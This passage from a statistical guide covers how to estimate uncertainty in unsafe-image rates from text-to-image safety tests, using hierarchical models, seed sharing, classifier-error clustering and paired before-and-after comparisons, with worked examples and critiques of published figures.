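A tester can also simulate many tables from the fitted model and see whether the real one looks unusual. Feng and colleagues used both checks and combined their p-values. Nine of the twelve combinations passed at the 5% level. They attribute the three failures to borderline p-values or to too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. The combined p-values are approximate because the combining method assumes independent tests, but both tests used the same counts. With 159 requests, a pass also doesn't rule out moderate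 departures from the beta shape.

The tester can check the model's predictions by holding back some seeds. The tester fits the model to the first 8 seeds and predicts how many prompts will still be clean after 16. With the parameters above, about 163 of the 256 prompts should be clean after 8 seeds and 146 after 16. Passing this check supports predictions for slightly more seeds than the observed K, but not for 1,000 seeds.

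### Quasi-binomial models

A tester who only wants an interval for the unsafe rate does not need the beta assumption. The quasi-binomial method keeps the binomial formula and multiplies its variance by a dispersion factor estimated from the data:

dispersion = B / (m(1 − m))

where B is the mean square between prompts from the analysis of variance. With equal K, the resulting standard error is identical to the one from the prompt averages. In the example with 8 prompts and 5 seeds, the dispersion is 0.711/0.174, or 4.1. Its square root turns the binomial standard error of 6.6 points into 13.3.

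The method assumes nothing about the distribution of p_i beyond its effect on the variance, so it still works if the distribution has two peaks or includes a group of harmless prompts. For the same reason, it cannot predict how many prompts would fail with more seeds, nor can it improve the estimate for a single prompt. It is also less suitable when K varies a lot, because it applies one factor to all prompts, while the design effect 1 + (K − 1)ρ is larger for prompts with more images.

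## Adding shared seeds, prompt families and harm categories to the model

The beta-binomial model and the intervals from prompt averages both treat prompts as independent draws. That assumption fails when many prompts are versions of one sentence, or when the images for all prompts start from the same random noise. A hierarchical logistic model handles these cases by giving each source of similarity its own term.

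### The model on the log-odds scale

The model works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.6. Log-odds can take any value, so terms can be added without producing an impossible probability:

log-odds of an unsafe image = intercept + category + family + prompt + seed

A family is a group of prompts with a common origin, such as paraphrases of one request or filled-in versions of one template. Each term after the intercept is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0. Fitting the model estimates one standard deviation for each kind of term. Prompts are nested in families, and families are nested in categories. Seeds are crossed with prompts if every prompt uses every seed. The R package lme4 fits this model with the formula `unsafe ~ 1 + (1|category) + (1|family) + (1|prompt) + (1|seed)`.

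The model has no term for a particular pairing of prompt and seed. Each pairing yields only one image, so any effect specific to that pairing is indistinguishable from other random variation.

With only the prompt term, the model is similar to the beta-binomial but has a different curve. An intercept of −3.99 and a standard deviation of 3.52 reproduce the 256-prompt test's 15.58% unsafe rate and the 57% of its prompts that had no unsafe images. This version predicts 6.3 prompts with sixteen unsafe images, compared with 6 in the test and 3.7 predicted by the beta-binomial. Its ρ is 0.54 instead of 0.49, which widens the margin for new prompts only from ±3.2 to ±3.4 points.

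### Why the intercept is not the unsafe rate

An intercept of −3.99 corresponds to an unsafe probability of 1.8% for a prompt in the middle of the distribution, far below the unsafe rate of 15.6%. The probability is 38% for a prompt one standard deviation above the middle and 0.05% for a prompt one standard deviation below. The riskier prompts therefore raise the average much more than the safer ones lower it.

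To get the unsafe rate, the tester draws many values for the random terms, adds them to the intercept, converts each total to a probability and averages the results. A common shortcut divides the intercept by √(1 + 0.346 × the summed variances of the terms) before converting it. Here the shortcut gives an unsafe rate of 15.0%.

The claim determines which terms need new random draws. For a claim about new prompts from the same harm categories, the tester keeps the estimated category terms, draws new values for the other terms, and weights the categories by their quotas. In a Bayesian fit, the tester repeats this for many plausible sets of parameters, and the spread of the resulting rates gives the interval.

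### Two different values of ρ

Software for logistic models often reports a ρ that does not belong in the design effect. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, give its formula, where σ is the standard deviation of the group term:

ρ on the log-odds scale = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

The π²/3 is the variance of a standard logistic distribution. The formula assumes that each verdict depends on a hidden continuous score, with an image counted as unsafe if its score passes a threshold. The resulting ρ is the correlation between two hidden scores, but the design effect is calculated from the correlation between two verdicts. Martin and colleagues therefore warn against using the log-odds version to plan a study.

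For the 256-prompt test, ρ is 0.79 on the log-odds scale and 0.54 on the probability scale. The gap is larger when unsafe images are rare. With σ = 1.5, ρ on the log-odds scale is 0.41 at any unsafe rate, but ρ on the probability scale, which is the correlation between verdicts, falls from 0.29 at a rate of 50% to 0.05 at a rate of 1%. With 16 seeds and a 1% rate, a tester who used 0.41 would get a design effect of 7.1 instead of about 1.8.

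Published values of ρ may be on the scale of log-odds or of verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports values of 0.25 to 0.29 on the log-odds scale for comments grouped by scientific paper. At a rate of 50%, a value of 0.25 would correspond to about 0.19 on the verdict scale. There is no exact formula for the conversion, but the simulation that averages the intercept can also do this. The variance of the simulated probabilities, divided by μ(1 − μ), is the ρ for the design effect. The analysis of variance needs no conversion because it works directly with verdicts.

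### Prompt families

Adding paraphrases to a prompt list provides less information than adding unrelated prompts. For F families with M prompts each and K seeds per prompt, let ρ_F be the share of a verdict's variance that comes from the family and ρ_P the share that comes from the prompt within it. Then

variance with new families = μ(1 − μ)[ρ_F/F + ρ_P/(FM) + (1 − ρ_F − ρ_P)/(FMK)]

If the 256 prompts were 32 families of eight paraphrases, with ρ_F = 0.30 and ρ_P = 0.19, the margin for new families would be ±7.2 points, more than twice the ±3.2 for 256 unrelated prompts. Only more families can reduce the first term. The 30 template prompts that Qu and colleagues used were all variations of one sentence, so F is 1 and their data cannot be used to estimate how much another sentence would change the rate.

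Language-model tests give a rough idea of how much families can differ. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) builds questions from recommended practices in teaching, diet and caregiving, and includes a random term for the practice behind each question. The standard deviation of that term was between 0.78 and 1.58, depending on the domain. At 1.58, the odds of a correct answer are almost five times as high for a practice one standard deviation above average as for an average one.

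A tester who wants only the overall rate can account for prompt families without the logistic model. If the families are equal in size, the tester can treat each family's average as one data point and get a valid standard error, just as with prompt averages when the prompts are unrelated.

### Harm categories

The figures of Friedrich and colleagues allow an estimate of how much harm categories matter. They list the categories of the 609 prompts that gave an unsafe image in their random subsample of 4,000. Each category supplied about 400 prompts, so the unsafe rate was about 39% for nudity, 32% for violence, 17% for self-harm and 5% for animal cruelty. Differences between the categories, including the safe prompts, account for about 10% of the variance of a single verdict, roughly a fifth of the share that the beta-binomial fit attributes to prompts.

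Fixed category quotas remove this 10% from the variance for new prompts and would shrink the margin for the 256-prompt test from ±3.2 to about ±2.9 points.

Testers usually choose harm categories deliberately and want results for exactly those categories, so a separate fixed effect for each is the natural choice. Random category terms make sense if the tester also wants to draw conclusions about kinds of harm not on the list, or wants better estimates for categories with few prompts.

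### Partial pooling and priors

Partial pooling means each group's estimate combines its own data with the average of the other groups. The estimate moves further towards that average when the group has little data. The beta-binomial did this for single prompts, and the hierarchical model does it at every level.

In Friedrich and colleagues' subsample, the log-odds of the nine harm categories' unsafe rates have a mean of −1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.85. Suppose a smaller test has 26 prompts per category, with 16 seeds each, and finds an unsafe rate of 4.8% for animal cruelty. The log-odds of that rate are −3.0, with a standard error of about 0.6. Averaging this result with the overall mean, each weighted by its precision, gives log-odds of about −2.6, or a rate of 7%. If the category had 400 prompts with one seed each, the estimate would move only from 4.8% to about 5.2%.

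Pooling also gives a usable estimate for a category with no unsafe images, where the raw rate and its standard error are both 0. But it pulls a category's estimate towards the others even if that category's true rate is unusual.

The standard deviation between groups determines how far the estimates move, but it is hard to estimate from only a few groups. With nine categories, an estimate of 0.85 has a rough 95% interval of 0.57 to 1.6. With three or four, the best-fitting standard deviation is often exactly 0, which would mean the categories do not differ at all. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies of automatic grading, refits its most detailed model with Bayesian methods partly to avoid such estimates.

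A Bayesian model adds a prior, a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. A weak prior might make standard deviations from 0 to about 2 plausible and larger ones unlikely. With few groups, the prior can strongly influence the result, so the tester should refit the model with a wider prior and a narrower one.

An example from Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, shows how much a strong prior can affect a result. In their invented data, models A and B answer equally many questions correctly on two large tasks. On a third task with 200 questions, A gets 100 right and B gets 115. The bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes 0. Their hierarchical model gives an interval that favours B, which they call the correct conclusion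 because they designed the example so that B is slightly better. However, the interval favours B mainly because of the priors they chose, which amount to about 4,000 imaginary answers per task, with 50% correct for A and 52.5% for B.

### When every prompt uses the same seeds

Many testers run every prompt with the same K seeds, for example 0 to 15. If some of those seeds tend to produce unsafe images, they raise the rate for all prompts together. The variance for new prompts and new seeds is then

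between-prompt variance/P + between-seed variance/K + remaining variance/(PK)

The between-seed variance is the variance across seeds of the unsafe rate averaged over all possible prompts. Adding prompts does not reduce the middle term, because this variance is divided only by K. If each prompt has its own seeds, the variance is divided by PK instead and becomes part of the ordinary seed noise.

A small seed effect matters little in a test with 16 seeds but can dominate a large test with only one seed. The table assumes that the unsafe rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, which is about what a seed term with a standard deviation of only 0.1 on the log-odds scale would produce. The values of μ and ρ come from the 256-prompt test.

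| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Margin, different seeds for each prompt | Margin, same seeds for all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | ±3.2 | ±3.2 |
| 10,000 | 4 | ±0.6 | ±0.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 | ±0.7 | ±1.4 |
| 100,000 | 1 | ±0.2 | ±1.2 |

A test that uses the same seed for every prompt cannot estimate the between-seed variance, because it has no other seed to compare. Generating one image per prompt rules out clustering by prompt, but images that share a seed can still be clustered.

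Prompts run with the same seed number start from the same noise if the program resets the generator to that number before each prompt and the image size stays the same. If the program instead sets the seed once and then works through the prompt list, each prompt gets different noise. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) computes a separate seed for each prompt by multiplying the run's seed by 1,000,003 and adding the prompt's position in the list. Each image can then be reproduced on its own, even if a job restarts halfway, and no two prompts share a seed.

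Giving each prompt its own seeds removes the correlation that shared seeds create between prompts, and it requires no extra images. A tester who analyses existing data has to check the generation code to see whether prompts shared seeds.

### Evidence that seeds carry traits across prompts

The largest study of seeds is *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024). It ran 22,512 prompts with seeds 0 to 1,023 on two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, producing about 46 million images. The program reset the seed for each prompt, so each seed gave the same noise for every prompt.

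A classifier trained on these images identified which of the 1,024 seeds had produced a new image with more than 99.9% accuracy. Some seeds tended to produce grayscale pictures, borders or large areas of white sky, whatever the prompt. Seeds also affected the position and size of the main object. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real photographs, and lower is better. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best seed had an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97. The ranking of seeds was similar on a second set of prompts.

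These results make a shared effect on safety plausible, since a classifier's output might depend on composition or colour. But the study did not measure safety, its prompts described ordinary scenes, and both models are now old.

Later work does not settle the question. *VisualPrompter* (2025) tested whether images from two newer models, FLUX-dev and Janus-Pro, matched their prompts, using five seeds per model on a benchmark of more than a thousand prompts. Average scores barely changed between seeds, and the paper calls the influence of seeds negligible. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes noise that suits one prompt's meaning better than other noise does. This effect depends on the pairing of noise and prompt, so it adds to the variation within prompts rather than shifting all prompts together.

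### The 5 × 5 table of training and generation seeds

Friedrich and colleagues' tables cover five trained copies of each model and five generation seeds. In these tables, the generation seed accounts for 49.8% of the variance for the model trained on unfiltered data and 23.2% for the one trained on filtered data.

These percentages split the variance of 25 whole-test rates, each based on 10,000 images. If every rate uses the same prompts, as seems to be the case, then differences between prompts affect all 25 rates alike and add nothing to that variance. The percentages therefore don't show whether the prompt or the seed matters more for a single image. For the unfiltered model, the 25 rates have a standard deviation of 0.65 points, and half of that variance is about 0.01% of the variance of a single verdict. For the filtered model, the generation seed's share is about 0.1% of the variance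 of a single verdict.

The published shares are also too high, for the same reason that raw prompt averages overstate ρ. The shares match the variance of the five seed averages divided by the total variance, and each seed average still contains some noise. Subtracting that noise reduces the shares to about 28% and 11%.

A more serious problem is the likely copying error in each grid, where the first row and first column are identical. Leaving out both still leaves four generation seeds and four trained copies per model. The average unsafe rates for those seeds are:

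| Generation seed | Unfiltered training data | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| 314 | 22.6% | 19.7% |
| 789 | 21.8% | 17.7% |
| 137 | 21.4% | 17.4% |
| 1331 | 21.0% | 17.0% |

The seeds are in the same order for both models, which would happen by chance one time in 24. After subtracting noise, the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.6 points for the unfiltered model and 1.0 for the filtered one.

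Friedrich and colleagues do not state whether a generation seed gave every prompt the same noise. The matching order of the seeds does not prove that it did. If each prompt had its own noise but all trained copies received the same 10,000 pairs of prompt and noise, some seeds would still come out higher for every copy by chance, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.4 points. The estimated standard deviations are larger, but they are only weak evidence for shared noise because they come from four seeds and a table that probably contains an error. If the noise was shared, the standard error of about 0.4 points that Friedrich and colleagues give for a 10,000-prompt test is too small, and about 0.7 would be more realistic for the unfiltered model.

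### Intervals for a table with shared seeds

For a fixed prompt list, the tester can treat the K seed averages as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √K, with a t multiplier for K − 1 degrees of freedom. One of the unfiltered copies had rates of 21.9%, 22.9%, 22.0% and 20.9% with the four seeds above. The margin is ±1.3 points, compared with ±0.4 from the binomial formula for 40,000 images. The binomial margin is normally too wide for a fixed list, but it can be much too narrow when prompts share seeds.

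For new prompts and new seeds, both directions matter. The two-way clustered standard error of Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*, adds the variance clustered by prompt to the variance clustered by seed. It then subtracts the variance that ignores clustering, because both of the others include it. With a_i for the prompt averages, c_j for the seed averages and m for the overall rate, this is

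variance = (sum of (a_i − m)²)/P² + (sum of (c_j − m)²)/K² − m(1 − m)/(PK)

In the invented table with four prompts and four seeds, the three parts are 0.0234, 0.0078 and 0.0117, and the two-way standard error is 14.0 points. Clustering by prompt alone gives 15.3. The two-way standard error is smaller here because the seed averages happen to differ less than they normally would by chance. With few seeds, the two-way variance estimate can be far too small or even negative. A cautious tester would then use the larger of the two one-way standard errors.

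Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses a way to resample such a table:

1. Draw P prompts with replacement.
2. Separately, draw K seeds with replacement.
3. Fill the new table with the original verdicts for the drawn prompts and seeds, and calculate its unsafe rate.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

The method uses the same drawn seeds for every prompt in a resampled table, so it reproduces the effect of shared seeds. The two-stage bootstrap does not, because it draws seeds separately for each prompt.

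The pigeonhole bootstrap tends to give intervals that are somewhat too wide. In a complete table with K seeds, it counts the variance left after prompt and seed effects 3 − 2/K times. With 256 prompts, 16 seeds and no shared seed effect, the interval is about 6% too wide when ρ is 0.49 and about 29% too wide when ρ is 0.1. Owen cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap can be exact for this kind of data. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method becomes valid as the numbers of rows and columns grow, but four or even sixteen seeds are few for a result that relies on large numbers of both.

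McCullagh proposed the method for complete tables. Owen shows that it still works reasonably well when most cells are empty, as in customers' film ratings, so a tester can use it when some images are missing. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends resampling to more than two crossed factors, such as prompts, seeds and trained copies of a model.

### Classifier mistakes that repeat within a prompt

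A classifier's mistakes can also give images from one prompt the same label. In *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored how similar a prompt's images are, from 0 to 1. Images from DALL-E 3 scored 0.99 for a detailed description of an orange ball and 0.68 for a vaguer one. If a classifier mistakes red paint for blood in one image from a detailed prompt, it will probably do so in the others.

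Suppose no image in a test of 256 prompts with 16 seeds is unsafe, but the classifier flags 5% of them. If the false alarms are random, ρ is 0 and the standard error is 0.34 points. If the classifier flags every image from 5% of the prompts and no others, ρ is 1 and the standard error is 1.36 points. A tester might then wrongly conclude that a small group of prompts reliably defeats the model's safeguards. The interval would still be right for the rate at which this classifier labels images unsafe, but adding seeds would only produce more false alarms on the same prompts.

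A tester can tell the two explanations apart only with better labels. The tester can have people label at least two images per prompt for a random sample of prompts, mark where the classifier was wrong, and use the analysis of variance to estimate ρ for the errors. Arawjo's package can use human labels to correct an automatic judge, but it requires at least 15. If the errors repeat within prompts, the number of labelled prompts matters more than the number of labelled images.

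A model can also include the classifier. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes Bayesian models that jointly estimate a language model's performance and the biases of its automatic graders, and demonstrates them on simulated data. If several classifiers label the same images, the model for an image test could have a term for each classifier and one for each pairing of classifier and prompt. For one image model, the four classifiers Friedrich and colleagues used gave rates with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, about three times the standard error from prompts and seeds in the 256-prompt test. The classifiers apply different policies, so treating them as random draws makes little sense, and reporting each rate separately is clearer. Even if the classifiers agreed, they could all be making the same mistake.

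### When the full model is worth its cost

Prompt averages are usually enough to estimate the overall unsafe rate in a balanced test, or family averages if prompts come in families. They need no prior, no assumption about the distribution of the random terms and no conversion from log-odds. The hierarchical model is worth the extra work mainly when the tester wants rates for many small categories, when several kinds of grouping cross and some combinations have no data, or when the tester wants to estimate the size of each source of variation.

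*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes an incomplete table of results from 54 language models and 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. Because some combinations were not run, simple averages would mix differences between models with differences between the tasks they were tested on. The hierarchical model estimates these effects together and pools the combinations with few results.

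The gain in precision for an overall rate is less certain. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the longer publication that NIST announced, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their hierarchical models gave estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals when the model was well specified, but the narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. The hierarchical models also revealed a difference that averages hide between two tasks on which the language models scored about 83%. Results varied more between questions on one task and more between repeated answers on the other.

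The choice of method matters most in small tests. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with a cluster bootstrap. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped an AI agent changed only a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. Stability is useful, but a strong prior makes estimates stable even when they are wrong. The comparison uses *HiBayES*, a free package that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built at the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with nested data and high testing costs.

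A tester who fits the full model can check it against the prompt averages. If the table is balanced, each prompt has its own seeds and there are no prompt families, the two should give similar rates and intervals. A large difference in that case points to a strong prior, a poor fit or a rate computed from the intercept without averaging over the random terms.

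## Comparing two models on the same prompts

Many safety tests compare two models, such as an image generator before and after safety training. If both models run the same prompts, much of the variation between prompts cancels when the tester subtracts one model's rate from the other's.

### Subtracting prompt by prompt

The paired analysis turns each prompt into a single number:

1. Calculate the prompt's average under the first model, a_i, and under the second, b_i.
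2. Subtract them to get the difference d_i = a_i − b_i.
3. Average the P differences. This is the estimated difference between the two unsafe rates.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the d_i by √P. This is the standard error.

Suppose the model in the example with 8 prompts and 5 seeds goes through safety training and then runs the same prompts again:

| Prompt | Unsafe images before | Unsafe images after | d_i |
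|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |

The unsafe rate falls by 7.5 points, from 22.5% to 15%. The standard error, calculated from the per-prompt differences, is 5.3 points. Combining the standard errors of the two separate rates would give 16.6 points, because that method doesn't account for both models running the same prompts. Eight prompts are still too few for a conclusion, since the t interval runs from −4.9 to 19.9 points.

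A bootstrap also works if it draws whole prompts and keeps both models' images for each prompt together. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), a study of how image models handle number words, resamples its 64 groups of images this way, using the same draw for every condition. Drawing prompts separately for each model would break the pairing and make the interval wide again.

For a p-value, the tester can use a sign-flip test. It reverses the sign of each d_i at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. The `compare` function in Chandrahas's package *evalci* can run this test. The input should be one average per prompt for each model, as with the package's intervals.

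Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?*, followed the whole procedure for a video generator. They compared ordinary starting noise with noise that a small network had adjusted to the prompt, using 100 prompts and five seeds. A score for motion over time rose from 0.0770 to 0.0787 with the adjusted noise. The 95% interval for the rise was −0.0007 to 0.0042 and the sign-flip p-value was 0.17, so they reported no reliable improvement. They attribute this result to variation between prompts, but they did not separate that variation from the seed noise that remains after averaging five videos.

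### What the covariance saves

The variance of a difference between two prompt averages is

variance of d_i = variance of a_i + variance of b_i − 2 × covariance of a_i and b_i

Dividing by P gives the variance of the estimated difference. An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term. If the two sets of averages have the same variance v and a correlation of r, the right-hand side is 2v(1 − r). A correlation of 0.8 therefore removes four fifths of the variance, and an unpaired test would need five times as many prompts to be as precise.

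When the two models use separate seeds, the covariance comes entirely from their per-prompt unsafe probabilities, so the gain depends on how far the same prompts are risky for both models. Seed noise keeps the correlation between the models' per-prompt averages below 1. With 16 seeds and a ρ of 0.49, that correlation could not exceed about 0.94 even if both models had identical unsafe probabilities.

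Miller recommends paired differences for language models and calls the reduction in variance "free", but his worked example understates it. For two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, he says the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. His own formula gives 1/12, a fall of half. Because of this error, he estimates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, when it needs about 727.

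### A model before and after safety training

An invented test has 256 prompts and 16 seeds per prompt. The unsafe rate is 15.6% before safety training and 11.6% after. ρ is 0.49 for both versions, and the correlation between their prompt averages is 0.8. The fall of 4.0 points has three possible intervals:

| Analysis | Standard error | Margin | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images independent | 0.76 | ±1.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
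| Clustered by prompt, unpaired | 2.19 | ±4.3 | −0.3 to 8.3 |
| Clustered by prompt, paired | 0.99 | ±1.9 | 2.1 to 5.9 |

On the same images, we can rule out that the training had no effect if we use the paired analysis (p-value of about 0.00006), but not if we use the unpaired one. With pairing, a test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 2.8 points. The fall would have to be 6.1 points to have the same chance of detection without pairing.

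Treating the images as independent gives the right conclusion here, but it would give the wrong one if the rate had fallen by only 1.7 points. The fall would then be significant under that analysis but not under the paired one, which has a margin of about 2.0 points. The two margins are fairly close because the independent analysis makes two errors that partly offset each other. It ignores the clustering, which makes its margin too narrow, and the pairing, which makes it too wide. With these values of K and ρ, the errors would cancel at a correlation of about 0.88, but a tester cannot know the correlation without doing the paired analysis.

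The paired margin also depends on how evenly the training affects the prompts. If it cut every prompt's unsafe probability by about a quarter, the margin would be ±1.4 points. If it made a random quarter of the prompts completely safe and left the rest unchanged, the overall unsafe rate would fall by the same amount, but the margin would be ±2.1 points, because a new list of prompts might contain more or fewer of those that the training fixes.

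If a company only wants to know whether the rate changed on these 256 prompts, differences between prompts don't matter, and the margin is ±1.1 points.

### Why extra seeds help more in a comparison

Wang measured paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. At ordinary temperatures (0.7 to 1), repeated answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from repeated answers. The ratio was about one sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on software tasks.

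Averaging several answers to each prompt makes a paired comparison much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points for an unpaired comparison and 8 for a paired one, with one answer per problem. Pairing and averaging together reduce it to between 2 and 4 points.

Prompts account for most of the uncertainty in a single model's rate. Pairing two models' results by prompt cancels only the variation the models share, which includes much of the difficulty of each prompt. If the models use separate seeds, their sampling noise is independent, so it adds up instead of cancelling.

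Wang's simplest model of the data is an extreme case of this. Each question has a success probability drawn from a beta distribution with α + β = 1, and that probability is the same for both language models. ρ is then 0.5, almost the same as the 0.49 fitted to the 256-prompt image test. Variation between questions accounts for half the variance of one model's score on a single answer, but for none of the variance of the difference between the two models' scores.

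The before-and-after example is less extreme. For one image per prompt and model, prompts contribute 0.018 to the variance of the difference and seeds contribute 0.119. The table shows how the margins for new prompts change with the number of seeds:

| Seeds per prompt | Margin, rate before training | Prompts' share of its variance | Margin, paired difference | Prompts' share of its variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
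| 1 | ±4.4 | 49% | ±4.5 | 13% |
| 4 | ±3.5 | 79% | ±2.7 | 37% |
| 16 | ±3.2 | 94% | ±1.9 | 70% |
| Unlimited | ±3.1 | 100% | ±1.6 | 100% |

Going from 1 seed per prompt to 16 narrows the margin of error by about a quarter for a single model's rate and by more than half for the difference between two models. If a new prompt costs 20 times as much as an image, the best number of seeds per prompt is four or five for a single model and about eight for a comparison, even though each extra seed in a comparison requires two images. If prompts are free and the number of images is fixed, one seed per prompt is still best for a comparison.

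To measure this split, a tester calculates the variance of the d_i and subtracts the seed noise, which is the sum of the two models' within-prompt mean squares, divided by K. The subtraction matters more here than for a single model because the remainder is small. Without the subtraction, Wang's estimate of the question part on MATH500 was off by about 70% with five answers per question, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

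Wang's results may not carry over to images, because all his data come from tests of correctness and his plots include only pairs of models with fairly similar scores. At a low temperature of 0.2, the choice of questions became the larger source of noise on one programming test. Safety training might also affect some kinds of harm much more than others, which would leave more variation between prompts after pairing.

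No comparable measurement seems to exist for image safety, though researchers already collect suitable data. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* calculates an unsafe percentage for each prompt from ten images, so it would be easy to subtract one model's percentages from another's. The nearest evidence is about how much people would like the images. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) estimated preference scores for 50 prompts, with 20 images each, on several diffusion models. Some prompts tended to score high or low on all of them, but the pattern was noisy, so pairing two unrelated image models may improve precision less than pairing two versions of one model.

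### Giving both models the same seeds

The tester can also run each prompt with the same seeds on both models. If a seed that gives an unsafe image with one model tends to do so with the other, part of the seed noise cancels as well. *FlowCred* (2026), which compares candidate prompts for a video generator, shows that with M shared seeds, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance of the two scores, divided by M. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) connects sharing seeds to common random numbers, an older technique for making comparisons between simulations more precise.

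*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on language models. The researchers compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science. Sharing the random draws gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples. The saving reached 75% for very similar models but was almost zero for very different ones.

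In the before-and-after example, suppose that sharing seeds gives the two verdicts on a prompt a correlation of 0.5 from seed to seed:

| Claim and test size | Separate seeds | Shared seeds |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, 1 seed each | ±4.5 | ±3.4 |
| New prompts, 16 seeds each | ±1.9 | ±1.8 |
| Same prompts, 16 seeds each | ±1.1 | ±0.8 |

With 16 seeds and new prompts the gain is small, because averaging has already removed most of the seed noise.

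The correlation depends on whether both models turn the same noise into similar pictures. Two studies from 2023 found that models often do. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, diffusion models trained separately on the same small photographs produced nearly indistinguishable images from the same seed, and different versions of Stable Diffusion produced noticeably similar ones. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* found that models trained with different methods also turned the same noise into similar images, again on small photographs.

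Safety training can weaken this link. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a model with an adjustable safety setting, and the safer settings move its output further from the original model's. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) reports that existing methods for removing unsafe concepts often fail to preserve the structure and meaning of the original picture. Even when the layout is preserved, the classifier may label the two pictures differently, because the training is supposed to change the details that the classifier detects.

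Sharing seeds takes no extra work, so it is a sensible default. Ideally, each prompt has its own seeds and both models use them. The standard error of the d_i is then correct whether or not the verdicts are correlated. Wang's formulas for the split assume separate seeds, so with shared seeds the tester should calculate the seed noise from the differences between matching images. If the models use noise arrays of different sizes, the same seed number will not give them the same noise, and there is little reason to expect sharing to help.

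Image researchers already match seeds, but they do not always use the matching in their statistics. *Bi-Erasing* (2025) tests its safety method on the 4,703 I2P prompts with the seed the dataset lists for each. *Images Talk Back* (2026) gives all its methods the same starting noise for each of 553 prompts and six seeds, and reports the standard deviation of overall scores across seeds. This measures how much a score varies from seed to seed, not the uncertainty of the gap between two methods.

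### Two published comparisons without pairing

Friedrich and colleagues also used their 256 prompts to test whether the remaining unsafe images came from the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. They averaged the encoder's output across 400 unsafe prompts and across 400 safe ones, called the difference between the two averages an "unsafe direction", and removed that direction during generation. The unsafe rate went from 15.58% ± 1.11 to 16.82% ± 1.15. Removing a random direction of the same size gave 15.43% ± 1.11.

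The paper gives a margin for each rate but none for the rise of 1.24 points. With a ρ of 0.49, that margin could take very different values:

| Assumption | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| All images independent | ±1.6 |
| Clustered by prompt, unpaired | ±4.6 |
| Paired, correlation of 0.8 | ±2.1 |
| Paired, same change on every prompt, separate seeds | ±1.1 |

Only the last would make the rise significant, and shared seeds could narrow the margin further. Calculating the actual margin requires the 256 differences, their standard deviation, or both the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages and the standard error of each rate. The paper reports none of these. The number of images whose verdict changed would not be enough, because the changes might be concentrated in a few prompts.

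The researchers conclude that no single direction in the encoder accounts for the remaining risk. This conclusion holds for every row of the table, because even the widest interval allows a fall of only 3.4 points from 15.58%. We cannot tell from the published figures whether removing the direction made the model slightly less safe.

Pairing could change another of their conclusions. They trained one model on about 8 million images and another on 1 million, with the same 1.2% share of unsafe images. On the 10,000-prompt test, 20.62% of the first model's outputs and 21.47% of the second's were unsafe. They report a p-value of 0.145 and conclude that, with at least about 1 million training images, the safety rate depends on the proportion of unsafe images and not on their number. An unpaired test with a continuity correction gives exactly that p-value, although both models ran the same prompts.

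With one image per prompt, a paired test requires one more number, the count of prompts on which the two models got different verdicts. The difference would be significant if that count were below about 1,880. If the two models' verdicts were unrelated, the count would be about 3,320. Under Wang's rule of thumb for language models, that the paired variance roughly equals the variance of one model's score, it would be about 1,660, giving a p-value of 0.04. Even if the difference is significant, it is under one point and may partly be due to the choice of training seed. When the researchers retrained three of their models with another training seed, the rates moved by up to 0.4 points.

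### Many models or harm categories

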